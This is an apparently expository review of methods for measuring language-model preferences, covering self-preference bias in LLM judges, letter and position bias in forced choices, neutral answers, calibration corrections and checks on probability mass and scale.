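Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to reproductions of four studies, using 16 models and nine datasets. Two were by Chen, Wei and colleagues and by Chen, Wang and colleagues. The third, by Arjun Panickssery and others in 2024, was about news summaries. The fourth was a 2025 study by Mahbub and Feng, who disguised the authorship of answers by rewording them.

The table shows some contrasting results as percentages. AlpacaEval is a set of general requests to a chatbot. The votes for comparison responses can be calculated from the other two columns.

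| Judge and test | Vote for own losing response | Vote for comparison response | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 37.6 | 32.7 | +4.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5 | 20.6 | +22.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4 | 42.1 | +23.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 18.7 | 31.3 | −12.6 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN) | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 |

Under the third control, Qwen and Gemma looked similar on AlpacaEval. But Qwen gave other models' losing responses almost as much of the vote as its own, while Gemma gave its own more than twice as much. Of the 54 combinations of judge and test, 28 remained significant at the 5% level. If no judge had a preference, two or three would pass by chance. The true number may be lower than 28 because the significance test treats all comparisons as independent, although the same question can recur with several opponents.

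On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and Roytburg and colleagues attribute that share to the judges' uncertainty on questions they had failed. The figure matches the average relative reduction over the 50 results outside the summarisation tests. That average includes reductions of more than 100%, where a judge voted less for its own response than for the comparison response. Capping those at 100% would lower the average to about 85%. The judges in these 50 results gave their own losing responses an average vote of 39%, and about 5 percentage points of that remained after subtracting the baseline.

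The baseline also reversed a finding about model size. Chen, Wang and colleagues had concluded that larger models are less biased, partly because the gap after subtracting the true win rate was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and only 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B. The next table shows percentages for the repeated comparisons on AlpacaEval, all against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

| Qwen2.5 judge | Vote for own losing response | Vote for comparison response | Difference |
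| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7 | 49.1 | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4 | 43.7 | −2.3 |
| 7B | 35.8 | 32.5 | +3.3 |
| 14B | 24.9 | 15.7 | +9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3 | 10.4 | +11.9 |

The smallest model's votes were close to random, regardless of who had written the response. Its gap in the earlier study was large because it was guessing in contests that its own response should nearly always have lost. The larger models rarely voted for a losing response, but they did so more often when the response was their own.

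Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges favour their own wrong answers less if they reason in writing before voting. With the baseline, this proposed remedy had an inconsistent effect. Reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-14B's difference from 6.9 to 2.5 points on a coding test but raised it from −2.8 to 18.4 points on the maths test.

### Is the comparison response equally good?

Two responses can both lose to the same opponent, one narrowly and the other badly, and a judge that prefers the better of the two is judging well. This could produce the trend in the last table without any self-preference, if the 32B model's losses were narrow and many of the comparison responses came from weaker models. It could also explain the negative result for GPT-4, whose comparison summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3.

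Roytburg and colleagues checked for this. A judge's win rate and the average win rate of its comparison models were strongly correlated (0.85), so strong judges tended to get strong comparisons. On the maths, knowledge and coding tests, they also restricted the comparison responses to those from the two models closest to the judge in accuracy. They regard the results as consistent with the main ones, but the restriction matters for the judges with the largest differences. Qwen2.5-32B's difference fell from 11.6 points to 3.9, with a standard error of 3.9, and Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 12.8 to 7.9. Some of the difference that remained after applying the baseline may therefore reflect response quality.

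A second check used only comparison responses with the same wrong answer as the judge's, in case a judge accepts its own mistake because it still takes the answer to be correct. Qwen2.5-32B's difference stayed at 11.8 points. Neither check covers open-ended tasks, where quality is hardest to match.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) matched responses directly on quality. Two separate models scored every response from 0 to 10, and a pair counted as equal if the average scores differed by at most 0.25. The researchers measured how often a judge picked its own response from such a pair, whichever response came first, and subtracted a baseline measured on pairs written by other models. Of 20 judges, eight favoured their own responses, nine favoured those of other models and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked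 its own response in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%.

This baseline corrects for a judge's inconsistency but not for its preferences about style. Each pair of other models' responses counts twice, once with each response as the target, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge gives a consistent verdict. A judge that prefers long or formal answers will therefore still seem to favour itself if its own answers are long or formal. The matching is also rough, because the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same response, more than twice the margin for calling two responses equal, although averaging their scores reduces the error.

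#### Style and family

Style can contribute to the gap even when the two responses are equally good. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judge models give higher ratings than people do to text that the models find probable, whether or not they wrote it. A model usually finds its own text probable. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both responses in one style, the gap for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

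Whether to control for style depends on the claim. A judge that favours its own style distorts a ranking even if it can't identify its own responses, so an estimate of the harm should include the effect of style. If the claim is that a judge recognises and rewards its own work, style is a confound, and the comparison response should be in the judge's style. Perceived quality also confounds tests of recognition. According to *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026), stronger models are better at identifying their own text partly because they attribute text they consider good to themselves.

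A response from a related model shares much of the judge's style, but the judge may favor that response too, which would cancel some of the preference being measured. For this reason, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) exclude related models from the control in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Roytburg and colleagues kept them in and found that excluding them changed the average difference by only about 0.3 points. A study can report results with and without related models, just as it can with close and distant control answers.

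#### What matching discards

Outcome matching uses only questions that both the judge and at least one other model got wrong or answered less well than the opponent. Strong judges have few such questions. Qwen2.5-72B's difference of 20.0 points on the maths test is based on only 20 examples. The method also excludes mistakes that only the judge makes, though these may be the cases where it is most likely to favour its own answer. The result therefore applies to shared failures and may not hold for the rest of the judge's work.

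### Evidence from other controls

Pombal and colleagues found self-preference on criteria that a program can check. Judge models read code and decided whether it would pass each of a set of tests. On tests that the code failed, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code about 20 times as often as code from unrelated models. Mistakes by models that program better may be harder to spot, so the researchers repeated the calculation within groups of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and zero in the easiest, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. But GPT-5 could also miss a bug as a judge for the same reason it wrote the bug, and testing that would require another model's code with the same bug.

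Another option is to keep the response and change the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a model ranks its own medical answer with how outside judges rank the same answer, so the answer's quality can't explain a difference between the rankings. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect, which is hard to reconcile with deliberate favouritism.

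*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) varied both the author and the judge. It used data from an earlier experiment in which five models chose between descriptions of products, research papers and films written by humans and by the same five models, which gives a table of five authors by five judges. Żatuchin subtracted the judges' average preference for other models' text from their average preference for their own. Because every model appears once as its own judge, this removes both the general appeal of each author and the general leaning of each judge, as the double-centred matrix does for colours.

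The extra preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The preference that the models shared was far larger. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. GPT-4's raw rate of picking its own descriptions would therefore have looked like strong self-preference, even though the other models also favored them. The five models all date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin, who runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, declares a commercial interest in the question.

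In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), self-preference was no longer significant after controls for quality and the judges' severity, but labelling a response as the judge's own or another's did shift the scores. Authorship labels can therefore affect a model's scores even if it doesn't favour its own unlabelled work.

### Adjusting for length

Judges often prefer longer responses, so a model that writes at length may seem to favour itself. Chen, Wang and colleagues limited this by capping the length of all responses. Matching on length would be stricter but would discard still more pairs. Regression keeps every pair and estimates how the judge would vote if the lengths were equal. In its simplest form:

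log-odds of a vote for itself = *a* + *b* × (own length − other length)

Here *a* is the preference at equal length. In an invented example, suppose *a* is 0.2, *b* is 0.8 per hundred words, and the judge's responses are 50 words longer than the other model's. The log-odds are then 0.6, so the judge picks its own response about 65% of the time. At equal length the log-odds would be 0.2 and the judge would pick its own response about 55% of the time, so two thirds of the apparent preference comes from length.

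Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, use a measure of this kind, the length-controlled change in win rate. They had three models judge about 27,700 pairs of responses that people had already compared, and trained a small network to find features on which the responses differed, such as whether a response fulfils or refuses a harmful request. They then used a logistic regression to predict how much the win rate changes when a feature points towards one response instead of the other, with the other features held constant. For the harmful-request feature, the change was about six points lower for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for people, so these two models were less favourable than people to responses that complied.

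The adjustment has a cost. If longer responses are better because they contain more useful detail, holding length constant removes deserved wins along with the bias. A measure of quality has to go into the same regression. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, did this with human ratings of more than 5,000 responses:

judge's score = judge's severity + slope × human score + self-bias + family bias

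The self-bias term applies only to the judge's own responses, and the family term only to responses from other models in its family. The full regression model also allows for differences between the six qualities rated, such as helpfulness. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own responses, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. Longer responses got higher scores, but this link almost disappeared once the regression included the human ratings. Adding a term for length left the estimates of self-bias virtually unchanged, so length doesn't explain the self-preference in these data.

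Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 preferred responses from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. This appears to be a raw difference in rates, not adjusted for length. In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI response and people did not, the feature about harmful requests was active. Part of the apparent preference for OpenAI's models may therefore reflect a different standard for when to refuse.

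## Controlling for answer order and response format

Researchers measure many preferences with forced choices, as when a judge votes for response A or response B. A prompt might list "A: emerald" and "B: crimson" and ask for one letter. Because the model answers with a letter instead of a colour name, the names' frequencies and token counts no longer directly affect the score. But the result can now depend on the letters, the order of the options, the wording of the question, and the lack of any way to decline.

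### Letter, position and wording

Option A usually comes first, so a bias towards the letter A looks the same as a bias towards the first position. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, cites evidence that the letter matters more. According to its review of earlier work, the bias is well established but studies disagree on its direction, and telling a model the options are in random order doesn't remove it.

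One way to measure the bias is to offer a model the same thing twice. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did this with twelve models choosing between investments, each described by its expected return and standard deviation. They paired each of 170 portfolios with itself and computed a reflexivity score:

reflexivity = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

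A score of 1 means the model gave every letter the same probability, and 0 means it gave one letter all the probability. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.84, but GPT-4o averaged 0.009, and the averages for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma-4-31B rounded to zero. The last three models gave nearly all the probability to one letter even though the options were identical.

Answer order mattered less when the options differed clearly. Seven open models chose between pairs of portfolios, with each pair shown in both orders. The models never picked the same letter in both orders when one portfolio had a higher return and lower risk. They did so for 14% of pairs when the higher return came with higher risk, and for 42% when the two portfolios were about equally attractive to the model.

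Correcting for answer order doesn't remove the effects of wording. Even with that correction, rewriting the question in a compact layout cut the estimated risk aversion of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.0091 to 0.00015. The sign of the preference was more stable than its size, since all seven open models came out as risk averse under all three wordings.

### Showing each option under both labels

The standard remedy is counterbalancing, which means asking every question in both orders and averaging. With log-probabilities, the calculation for two options is:

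gap = ½ × [(log P(A) − log P(B)) with the target as A − (log P(A) − log P(B)) with the target as B]

Subtracting one term from the other removes a bias towards one letter, which has the same sign in both terms, but keeps a preference for the target, which changes sign. For example, if the log-probability of "A" is 5.0 nats below that of "B" when A is emerald, and 6.0 nats below when A is crimson, the gap is ½ × (−5.0 + 6.0), or 0.5 nats in favour of emerald.

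With more than two options, the number of possible orders grows quickly. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) describes a method that requires less computation than testing every order. It rotates the list so that every option takes every position once, then averages the log-probabilities. For three options, this uses three of the six possible orders, so the results can still depend on which option follows which.

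Researchers who see only the model's answers average its choice rates across the two orders instead, but this average misses some information. For example, two invented models each answer the emerald question 20 times in each order.

| Model | Emerald chosen when it is A | Emerald chosen when it is B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indifferent | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.5 |
| Always answers B | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0.5 |

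Both models score exactly 0.5, although the second may have ignored the colours, or its letter bias may be hiding a preference between them. The model with the 0.5-nat gap would most likely answer B all 40 times, so its choice rate would also be 0.5. Log-probabilities can reveal such a preference, but counting answers would require far more samples or a second figure alongside the average to do so.

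### The position-lock study

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found this problem in real models. They use the term "position lock" for when a model returns the same answer letter regardless of which option it labels. They wrote 18 dilemmas with no right answer, such as a conflict between loyalty and fairness, and posed them in Korean to nine models from five companies. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times with a single letter, 20 times for each order of the options.

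To summarise how firmly a model takes sides, they used an extremity index. With *P* for the share of answers that pick a given side of a dilemma:

extremity = average over dilemmas of 2 × |*P* − 0.5|

The index is 1 if a model always takes the same side of each dilemma and 0 if it splits every dilemma evenly. Won and colleagues count a dilemma as locked if the model mostly picks the same letter in both orders. The table shows five of the nine models.

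| Model | Extremity | Locked dilemmas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 | 18 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 of 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 of 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 of 18 |

Judging by extremity alone, DeepSeek's model has almost no opinions. In fact it answered B 95% of the time.

Across the nine models, extremity and the share of locked dilemmas correlated at −0.986. Much of this is built in, because a fully locked dilemma has *P* = 0.5 and adds nothing to extremity. A model's extremity therefore can't be much higher than its share of unlocked dilemmas. For Opus this ceiling is about 0.39, and its extremity was 0.34. Won and colleagues call the correlation a consequence of the definitions, not a finding. They consider extremity on the unlocked dilemmas alone more informative, and it was 0.62 for Opus and 0.87 for Sonnet.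 These figures cover only the dilemmas on which the model's choice of letter followed the content, so they can't replace the overall index.

#### The chance floor

An indifferent model that picks letters at random will sometimes look locked. In 20 random answers, A has the majority with probability 0.412, B has it with probability 0.412, and the rest are ties. The probability of the same majority letter in both orders is:

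0.412² + 0.412² = 0.339

About 6 of 18 dilemmas would look locked by chance. DeepSeek's 18 are far above that number, and Opus's 11 are clearly above it (p ≈ 0.017). Sonnet's 9 are not clearly above it (p ≈ 0.12), so Won and colleagues draw no conclusion about Sonnet.

#### The same model through another access path

Won and colleagues first tested the Claude models through Anthropic's command-line program for subscribers. They then repeated the test through the company's API, without reasoning and then with reasoning allowed. Each cell gives the share of locked dilemmas, then extremity.

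| Model | First client | API | API with reasoning allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.61, 0.34 | 0.39, 0.66 | 0.22, 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.50, 0.48 | 0.28, 0.79 | 0.17, 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.00, 0.06 | not available | 0.22, 0.63 |

Opus would have seemed fairly neutral to a researcher using the first client and about twice as decided to one using the API. Reasoning was off in both conditions, so it can't explain the difference. Even at the highest setting, Opus reasoned before only 17.6% of its answers.

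The client's hidden system prompt is a more likely cause. Adding a typical system prompt for an AI agent to the API requests changed Opus's choice rates by an average of 17 percentage points and Sonnet's by about 13. But it didn't move Opus's rates towards those from the command-line program, so the cause of that difference remains unknown.

Reasoning doesn't always reduce letter bias either. When Buchanan and Foster had four small open models explain their reasoning before choosing, the bias grew in all four. In Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 0.17 to 2.63 nats, and in Qwen3-8B it also changed direction. The models became more sensitive to the portfolios' returns too, but the bias grew by a larger factor.

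#### Prompt language and preambles

Translating the dilemmas into English changed the eight models' choice rates by 15 to 26 percentage points on average. Each model's preferred option changed on two to six of the 18 dilemmas. Extremity mostly rose, from 0.66 to 0.82 for Opus and from 0.85 to 0.98 for Haiku, so Haiku's choices remained more extreme than Opus's. The English prompts were also shorter, so language may not be the only cause.

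To test whether a persona changes a model's values, Won and colleagues compare a persona such as "you value loyalty above all" (an invented wording) with an irrelevant preamble rather than the bare question. This controls for the effect of having any preamble. They tried this with only ten answers per condition and drew no conclusions from the results.

Won and colleagues claim that a low extremity has no clear interpretation until the researcher has ruled out a lock. They don't claim that the reasoning condition reveals a model's true values, that a client changes those values, or that locks are common in everyday use. Locks are less likely to create false disagreements between models, because a locked model's choice rate stays near 0.5 and rarely appears to favor a side. Grok-3 and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of the 18 dilemmas, even when Won and colleagues ignored choice rates between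 0.4 and 0.6.

### A lock as a sign of indifference

*Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of whether models have coherent values, interprets the same behaviour differently. It argues that a model with no preference still has to answer, and that always writing "A" is one way to express indifference. If so, an average of 0.5 is the right result.

One study's main example is GPT-4o choosing between a car and a sum of money. At $3,000, the model answered A in both orders. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car. The study also found that counting a pair as 50–50 when a model gave the same letter in both orders made the model's other choices easier to predict.

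Buchanan and Foster's portfolio results fit this account, since locks were common between equally attractive options and absent when one option was clearly better. The account fits the position-lock study less well. If Opus was indifferent on 11 dilemmas, using a different client shouldn't have made its preferences so much clearer, unless the client's system prompt changed those preferences as well as its letter bias.

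Changing the stakes can help decide between the two explanations. A model that answers A in both orders at $3,000 but picks the money in either position at $10,000 is responding to the content and is probably close to indifferent at the lower sum. If it also answered A in both orders when the choice was between a car and one dollar, its answers wouldn't be evidence of how much it values the car. Dilemmas with fixed stakes, like those of Won and colleagues, don't allow this check.

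### Letting the model abstain

A more direct approach is to offer "no preference" as an answer. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this option on 24 models. They measured stated preferences by asking which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should generally take priority. They measured revealed preferences with 3,000 dilemmas in which each action supports certain values. They ranked 16 values from each set of answers and calculated the rank correlation between the two.

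In the forced format a model had to pick a side, while the expanded format also let it answer that the two were equal or that it depends. In the expanded format, models answered neutrally on 48.2% to 100% of the questions about stated preferences.

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Agreement between the rankings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models |
| Expanded | Forced | Much higher, e.g. from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
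| Expanded | Expanded | Near zero or negative for many models |

The same models can therefore seem to act on their stated values or not, depending on where the researcher allows a neutral answer.

#### Whether to exclude neutral answers

Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of both rankings. They reasoned that "it depends" doesn't show which value is preferred, and that keeping such answers would produce too many ties to rank the 16 values. The higher agreement in the second row supports this choice, since it suggests that forcing an answer to these questions mostly added noise.

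But the answers left after excluding neutral ones may be few and unusual. The questions about stated preferences covered 240 ordered pairs of values in five wordings, or 1,200 questions in all. A model that answers neutrally 95% of the time leaves 60 answers for ranking 16 values. The near-zero agreement in the last row may therefore reflect a shortage of data as much as a conflict between stated values and choices. Excluding neutral answers also changes the claim from "the model's choices match its stated values" to "they match where the model states a clear priority". Mahajan and colleagues conclude that future studies should model neutrality instead of discarding it.

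The way neutral answers are counted can greatly change the size of a measured preference. In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, a model picks emerald 12 times, crimson 8 times and "no preference" 80 times. If the neutral answers are excluded, emerald wins 60% to 40%, a gap of 20 points. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gives half a vote to each option when an answer is unreadable. Counting the neutral answers the same way makes the result 52% to 48%, a gap of 4 points. The 20-point gap describes the model's leaning when it has one, while the 4-point gap is closer to what a user would notice.

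Excluding neutral answers is riskiest when comparing a model before and after training, because training can change how often the model gives them. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, tuned a model to write shorter, less formal Korean and tested it on questions about social groups where the right answer was "unknown". The tuned models gave some other answer 0.82 percentage points more often than the base model, while control models trained on the same prompts with unedited responses did so 1.53 points less often. Excluding the "unknown" answers therefore leaves different questions for each model, so Han doesn't treat a change in the share of stereotyped answers among the rest as a change in preference.

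The neutral option needs its own controls. Mahajan and colleagues always listed the neutral answers as C and D, so a model that favours later letters would look neutral. Rotating all the options would fix this. Adding an option can also change how strongly a model prefers one of the other two. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both others, the log-odds between the original two shifted in every model, most of all in Gemma-4-31B.

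#### Refusals that look like answers

Some models abstain even when the prompt doesn't offer that option. Opus refused to give a single letter in 74 of 720 answers through the API, usually because the choice depended on the situation or wasn't its to make. It never refused through the command-line program.

A scoring rule can miscount refusals as choices. Won and colleagues first accepted an A or B anywhere in a response. On one dilemma, Haiku declined to choose in 26 of 40 responses, with sentences such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". The rule extracted letters from these refusals, which made the dilemma look locked. When the researchers counted only responses that began with A or B, the dilemma no longer looked locked.

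### Corrections for response bias

If a study can't run every question in both orders, it can estimate the letter bias separately and subtract it. *RBCorr* does this with about 100 questions whose right answers are spread evenly over the options. It averages each option's log-probability over these questions and subtracts that average from the option's score on every other question. The method resembles batch calibration, but the even spread keeps real differences in how often each option is right out of the averages.

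The table shows the accuracy of the base model Llama-3.1-8B in percent, with the two older corrections for comparison.

| Test | Uncorrected | Content-free calibration | Batch calibration | *RBCorr* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bAbI (yes or no) | 59.0 | 70.8 | 85.5 | 87.9 |
| SNLI (three options) | 49.0 | 60.7 | 53.3 | 54.4 |
| MMLU science (four options) | 52.1 | 41.6 | 52.4 | 52.3 |

The gain was large where the model leaned strongly towards one answer, and close to zero on MMLU, where its answers were already fairly evenly spread.

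A correction estimated in one setting rarely works in another. Corrections kept at least 80% of their benefit in only 10% of transfers to a different model or prompt format, and in 22% of transfers to a different test. Buchanan and Foster's results also suggest this, since Qwen3-8B leaned towards A on one set of portfolio pairs and towards B on another.

Preference questions have no correct answers to balance, but asking each one in both orders has the same effect, because each option then appears equally often under each letter. *RBCorr*'s subtraction gives exactly the counterbalanced gap from the formula above when there are two options and the calibration set contains only the question and its reversed copy.

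Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, change the test instead of the scores. They ask a model about 1,000 times to choose between meaningless strings and record how often it picks each position. They then place the right answer in each position with a probability inversely proportional to that rate. If a model picks position *i* with probability *p_i* out of *n* positions, its chance of hitting the right answer by position alone is:

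lucky rate = *n* / (1/*p*₁ + … + 1/*p_n*)

The harmonic mean of the rates at which a model picks each of *n* answer positions is never more than 1/*n*. For a model that picks the first of four positions 70% of the time and the others 10% each, it is 12.7%.

Placing the right answer at random already gives every model, however biased, a lucky rate (the chance of guessing correctly) of exactly 1/*n* with *n* options. *SCOPE* lowers the rate below 1/*n*, which penalises the most biased models most. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lucky rate was 0.4%, so a model with the same bias that only guessed would score far below an unbiased guesser.

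*SCOPE* also moves the most similar wrong answer away from the right one. Jeong and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet 500 common-sense questions five times each. According to their results table, the number it answered correctly all five times rose from 337 to 398, but the number it answered wrongly all five times also rose, from 34 to 59. Simply taking the majority answer over ten random orders gave 389 and 33, which is arguably better. (The paper's text gives different figures for some of these results.)

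*SCOPE* is unsuitable for measuring preferences because preference questions have no right answer. Treating emerald as the right answer would put it mostly in the positions the model avoids, which would bias the test against emerald. The meaningless questions can still serve as a quick check for letter bias if they use the same format as the real ones.

### What to report with a forced-choice gap

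The results in this table are invented. They represent an experiment with 20 wordings of the choice between emerald and crimson, and 20 answers to each wording in each order.

| Figure | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Emerald's choice rate as A and as B | 34% and 78% |
| Average of the two | 56% |
| Wordings with the same majority letter in both orders | 9 of 20, where an indifferent model would average about 7 |
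| Emerald's choice rate on the other wordings | 61% |
| Refusals and unreadable answers | 2%, left out |
| Neutral answers when the prompt allows them | 70% |
| Emerald's share with neutral answers left out, and with them split evenly | 60% and 53% |
| Conditions | Model version, client, system prompt, reasoning setting, language and date |

Nine locked wordings are not clearly more than chance would produce, but the difference between 34% and 78% in the first row is far too large for chance and shows a strong leaning towards B. The two choice rates use all 800 answers, while the count of locked wordings reduces each set of 20 to its majority letter. Reporting only the average would hide the leaning.

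## Checking the gap before interpreting it

A gap measured against a sensible control can still mislead. The model may have been about to write something other than an answer, the measure may come out positive for anything, or one unusual control may account for the whole difference. The checks below are listed in the order to run them. Checks 1 and 2 need only probabilities that the researcher already has. Checks 3 and 4 try the measure on cases where the right result is known, and checks 5 to 7 test the particular result.

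### 1. How much probability the candidates hold

A preference gap leaves out how likely the model is to give either answer at all, so *Why Steering Works* pairs its preference log-odds with a second figure, the utility log-odds. For two answers *a* and *b*:

utility log-odds = log [(P(a) + P(b)) / (1 − P(a) − P(b))]

In the tuned model of the running example, emerald and crimson together have a probability of about 0.5%, so their utility log-odds are −5.3. Blue and green together have 50%, so theirs are 0. Users would therefore notice a gap of a given size far more easily between blue and green than between emerald and crimson.

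The two figures can also move in opposite directions. When the researchers steered a model towards a trait by altering its internal activations, stronger steering raised the preference log-odds until they levelled off, but the utility log-odds peaked with almost no steering and then declined. A strongly steered model can therefore show a large preference between two answers even though it would hardly ever write either.

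A low total is sometimes fine. If the other 99.5% belongs to other colours, the model is answering the question, and emerald and crimson are rare answers. If it belongs to something else, the gap compares two answers the model isn't choosing between. You can tell which is happening by adding up the probabilities of as many colour names as practical, looking at the most probable token, and letting the model continue writing from that token.

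*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a severe failure. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 readers would get the question right, with five permitted answers from 10 to 90. The models began by answering the quoted question instead. In one example, the letter A had nearly all of the probability, and the five numbers together had about five trillionths. Rescaling those five to add up to one still produced a forecast, with no sign that anything was wrong. When a case the reader got right was compared with one the reader got wrong, the first had the higher forecast only 49% of the time, averaged over three Qwen3 models, where chance is 50%.

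The fix was to begin the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". The median share of probability on numbers then rose from below one half to above it for all nine models tested this way. The 49% figure rose to 62%. The forecasts were still slightly less accurate, by squared error, than always answering 50.

Guo and colleagues treat a median share below one half as a warning. Ansari used lower cut-offs in the study of number choice, discarding any result where valid numbers held less than 0.01% of the probability and requiring 10% for the main comparisons. No cut-off is decisive. In a common test of a model's confidence, "True" and "False" had a median total of at most 0.000005% on trivia questions, yet the ratio between them ranked right answers above wrong ones 86% of the time. Guo and colleagues could establish this because trivia questions have correct answers. Preferences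 don't, so the nearest substitute is a planted preference, as in check 4.

A high total probability can mislead too. When the same researchers put a space before each of five permitted ratings, the ratings' total in one model rose from 0.001% to 99.4%. But the space was a separate token in the vocabulary, and the researchers scored only the first token, so all five ratings got the same score. Listing the permitted answers in the prompt also raises their total, though *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that this doesn't necessarily help the model choose between them.

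Studies of training need this check before and after training. In the reproduction of subliminal learning by van der Weijden and colleagues, 99% of Qwen's replies about favourite animals were valid answers before training on a biased teacher's numbers, but only about 50% were afterwards. Most of the rest neither named an animal in the requested form nor refused. An animal's share of the valid answers could therefore double without the model naming it any more often. With politicians, Qwen refused 20% to 25% of the time before training and less often afterwards. Fewer refusals could raise every politician's rate by a third at most, far too little to explain the rise in mentions of Trump.

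### 2. Whether the result survives a change of scale

Van der Weijden and colleagues report the rise in mentions of Trump as a log-odds ratio of about 8.6. The log-odds of an answer, log [P / (1 − P)], compare its probability with the probability of everything else the model might say. They are almost the same as the log-probability for rare answers but differ for common ones, because a log-probability can't rise above zero while log-odds have no upper limit. The first row of the table gives this rise, and the other two rows are invented.

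| Rate before and after | Percentage points | Log-probability | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06% to 78% | +78 | +7.2 | +8.6 |
| 0.1% to 1% | +0.9 | +2.3 | +2.3 |
| 50% to 90% | +40 | +0.6 | +2.2 |

The last two changes are about equal in log-odds, but one is more than forty times the other in percentage points. Claims that one preference is stronger than another therefore depend the most on the choice of scale. The reproduction found larger log-odds ratios for politicians than for animals, but warns that the ratio depends heavily on how often the control student already gives the answer.

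When a single answer is compared with itself, the direction of the change is the same on all three scales. Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named that animal less often than the control student did, so the change is a drop on every scale. The results for these three animals also call for caution because each rests on five training runs that all used the same teacher data, and van der Weijden and colleagues did not correct for the number of animals tested. They ask readers to treat each animal as one replication, not as a separate significance test.

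A difference of differences can change sign depending on whether it is measured in probability or log probability. Suppose training raises the target from 1% to 3% and the control from 20% to 30%. The target gained 8 percentage points less than the control in probability, but 0.7 nats more in log probability, so the claim has to specify the scale. If the sign depends on the scale, it is better to use a control that started at about the same probability as the target.

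Some results hold in both percentage points and log-odds. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 24 models refuse requests that would shift power between people. The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of requests to make someone else lose power, and 23.6% of requests to take power from someone for oneself. The last figure exceeds the sum of the other two by 6.0 points (95% interval 1.1 to 11.0). *PowerBench* repeated the test in log-odds because the models that refuse most dominate an average in percentage points. The odds of refusing the third kind of request were 1.69 times what the sum would predict (1.20 to 2.46).

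### 3. Whether the gap is absent where it should be

A negative control is a case where a working measure should show no gap. For a forced choice, the simplest is to offer the same option twice. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) found that three commercial models built to choose from a list gave different probabilities to identical copies of a correct choice, partly because of their positions. In this format, a gap between two different options is weak evidence of a preference unless it exceeds the gap between identical ones.

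Kumar and Chopra (2026) ran a more thorough set of controls in *Authority Bias in Language Models*. They gave models trivia questions with a note that attributed a wrong answer to a "verified source". In seven of eight models, the note overturned about 45% to 88% of the answers the model had got right without it. They then compared the models' internal activations with and without such notes and called the average shift a direction. Adding this direction to prompts without a note overturned 16% to 59% of right answers in four of the five open models. Three of their controls address different explanations for that result.

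| Control | Explanation it tests | Answers overturned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction recalculated after shuffling the labels on the prompts | The method produces an effective direction from any data | No more than the baseline |
| Plain factual note of the same length in place of the endorsement | Any extra note has this effect | 0.0% to 2.9% |
| Random direction | Any disturbance of the activations has this effect | Within 1 to 2 points of the baseline |

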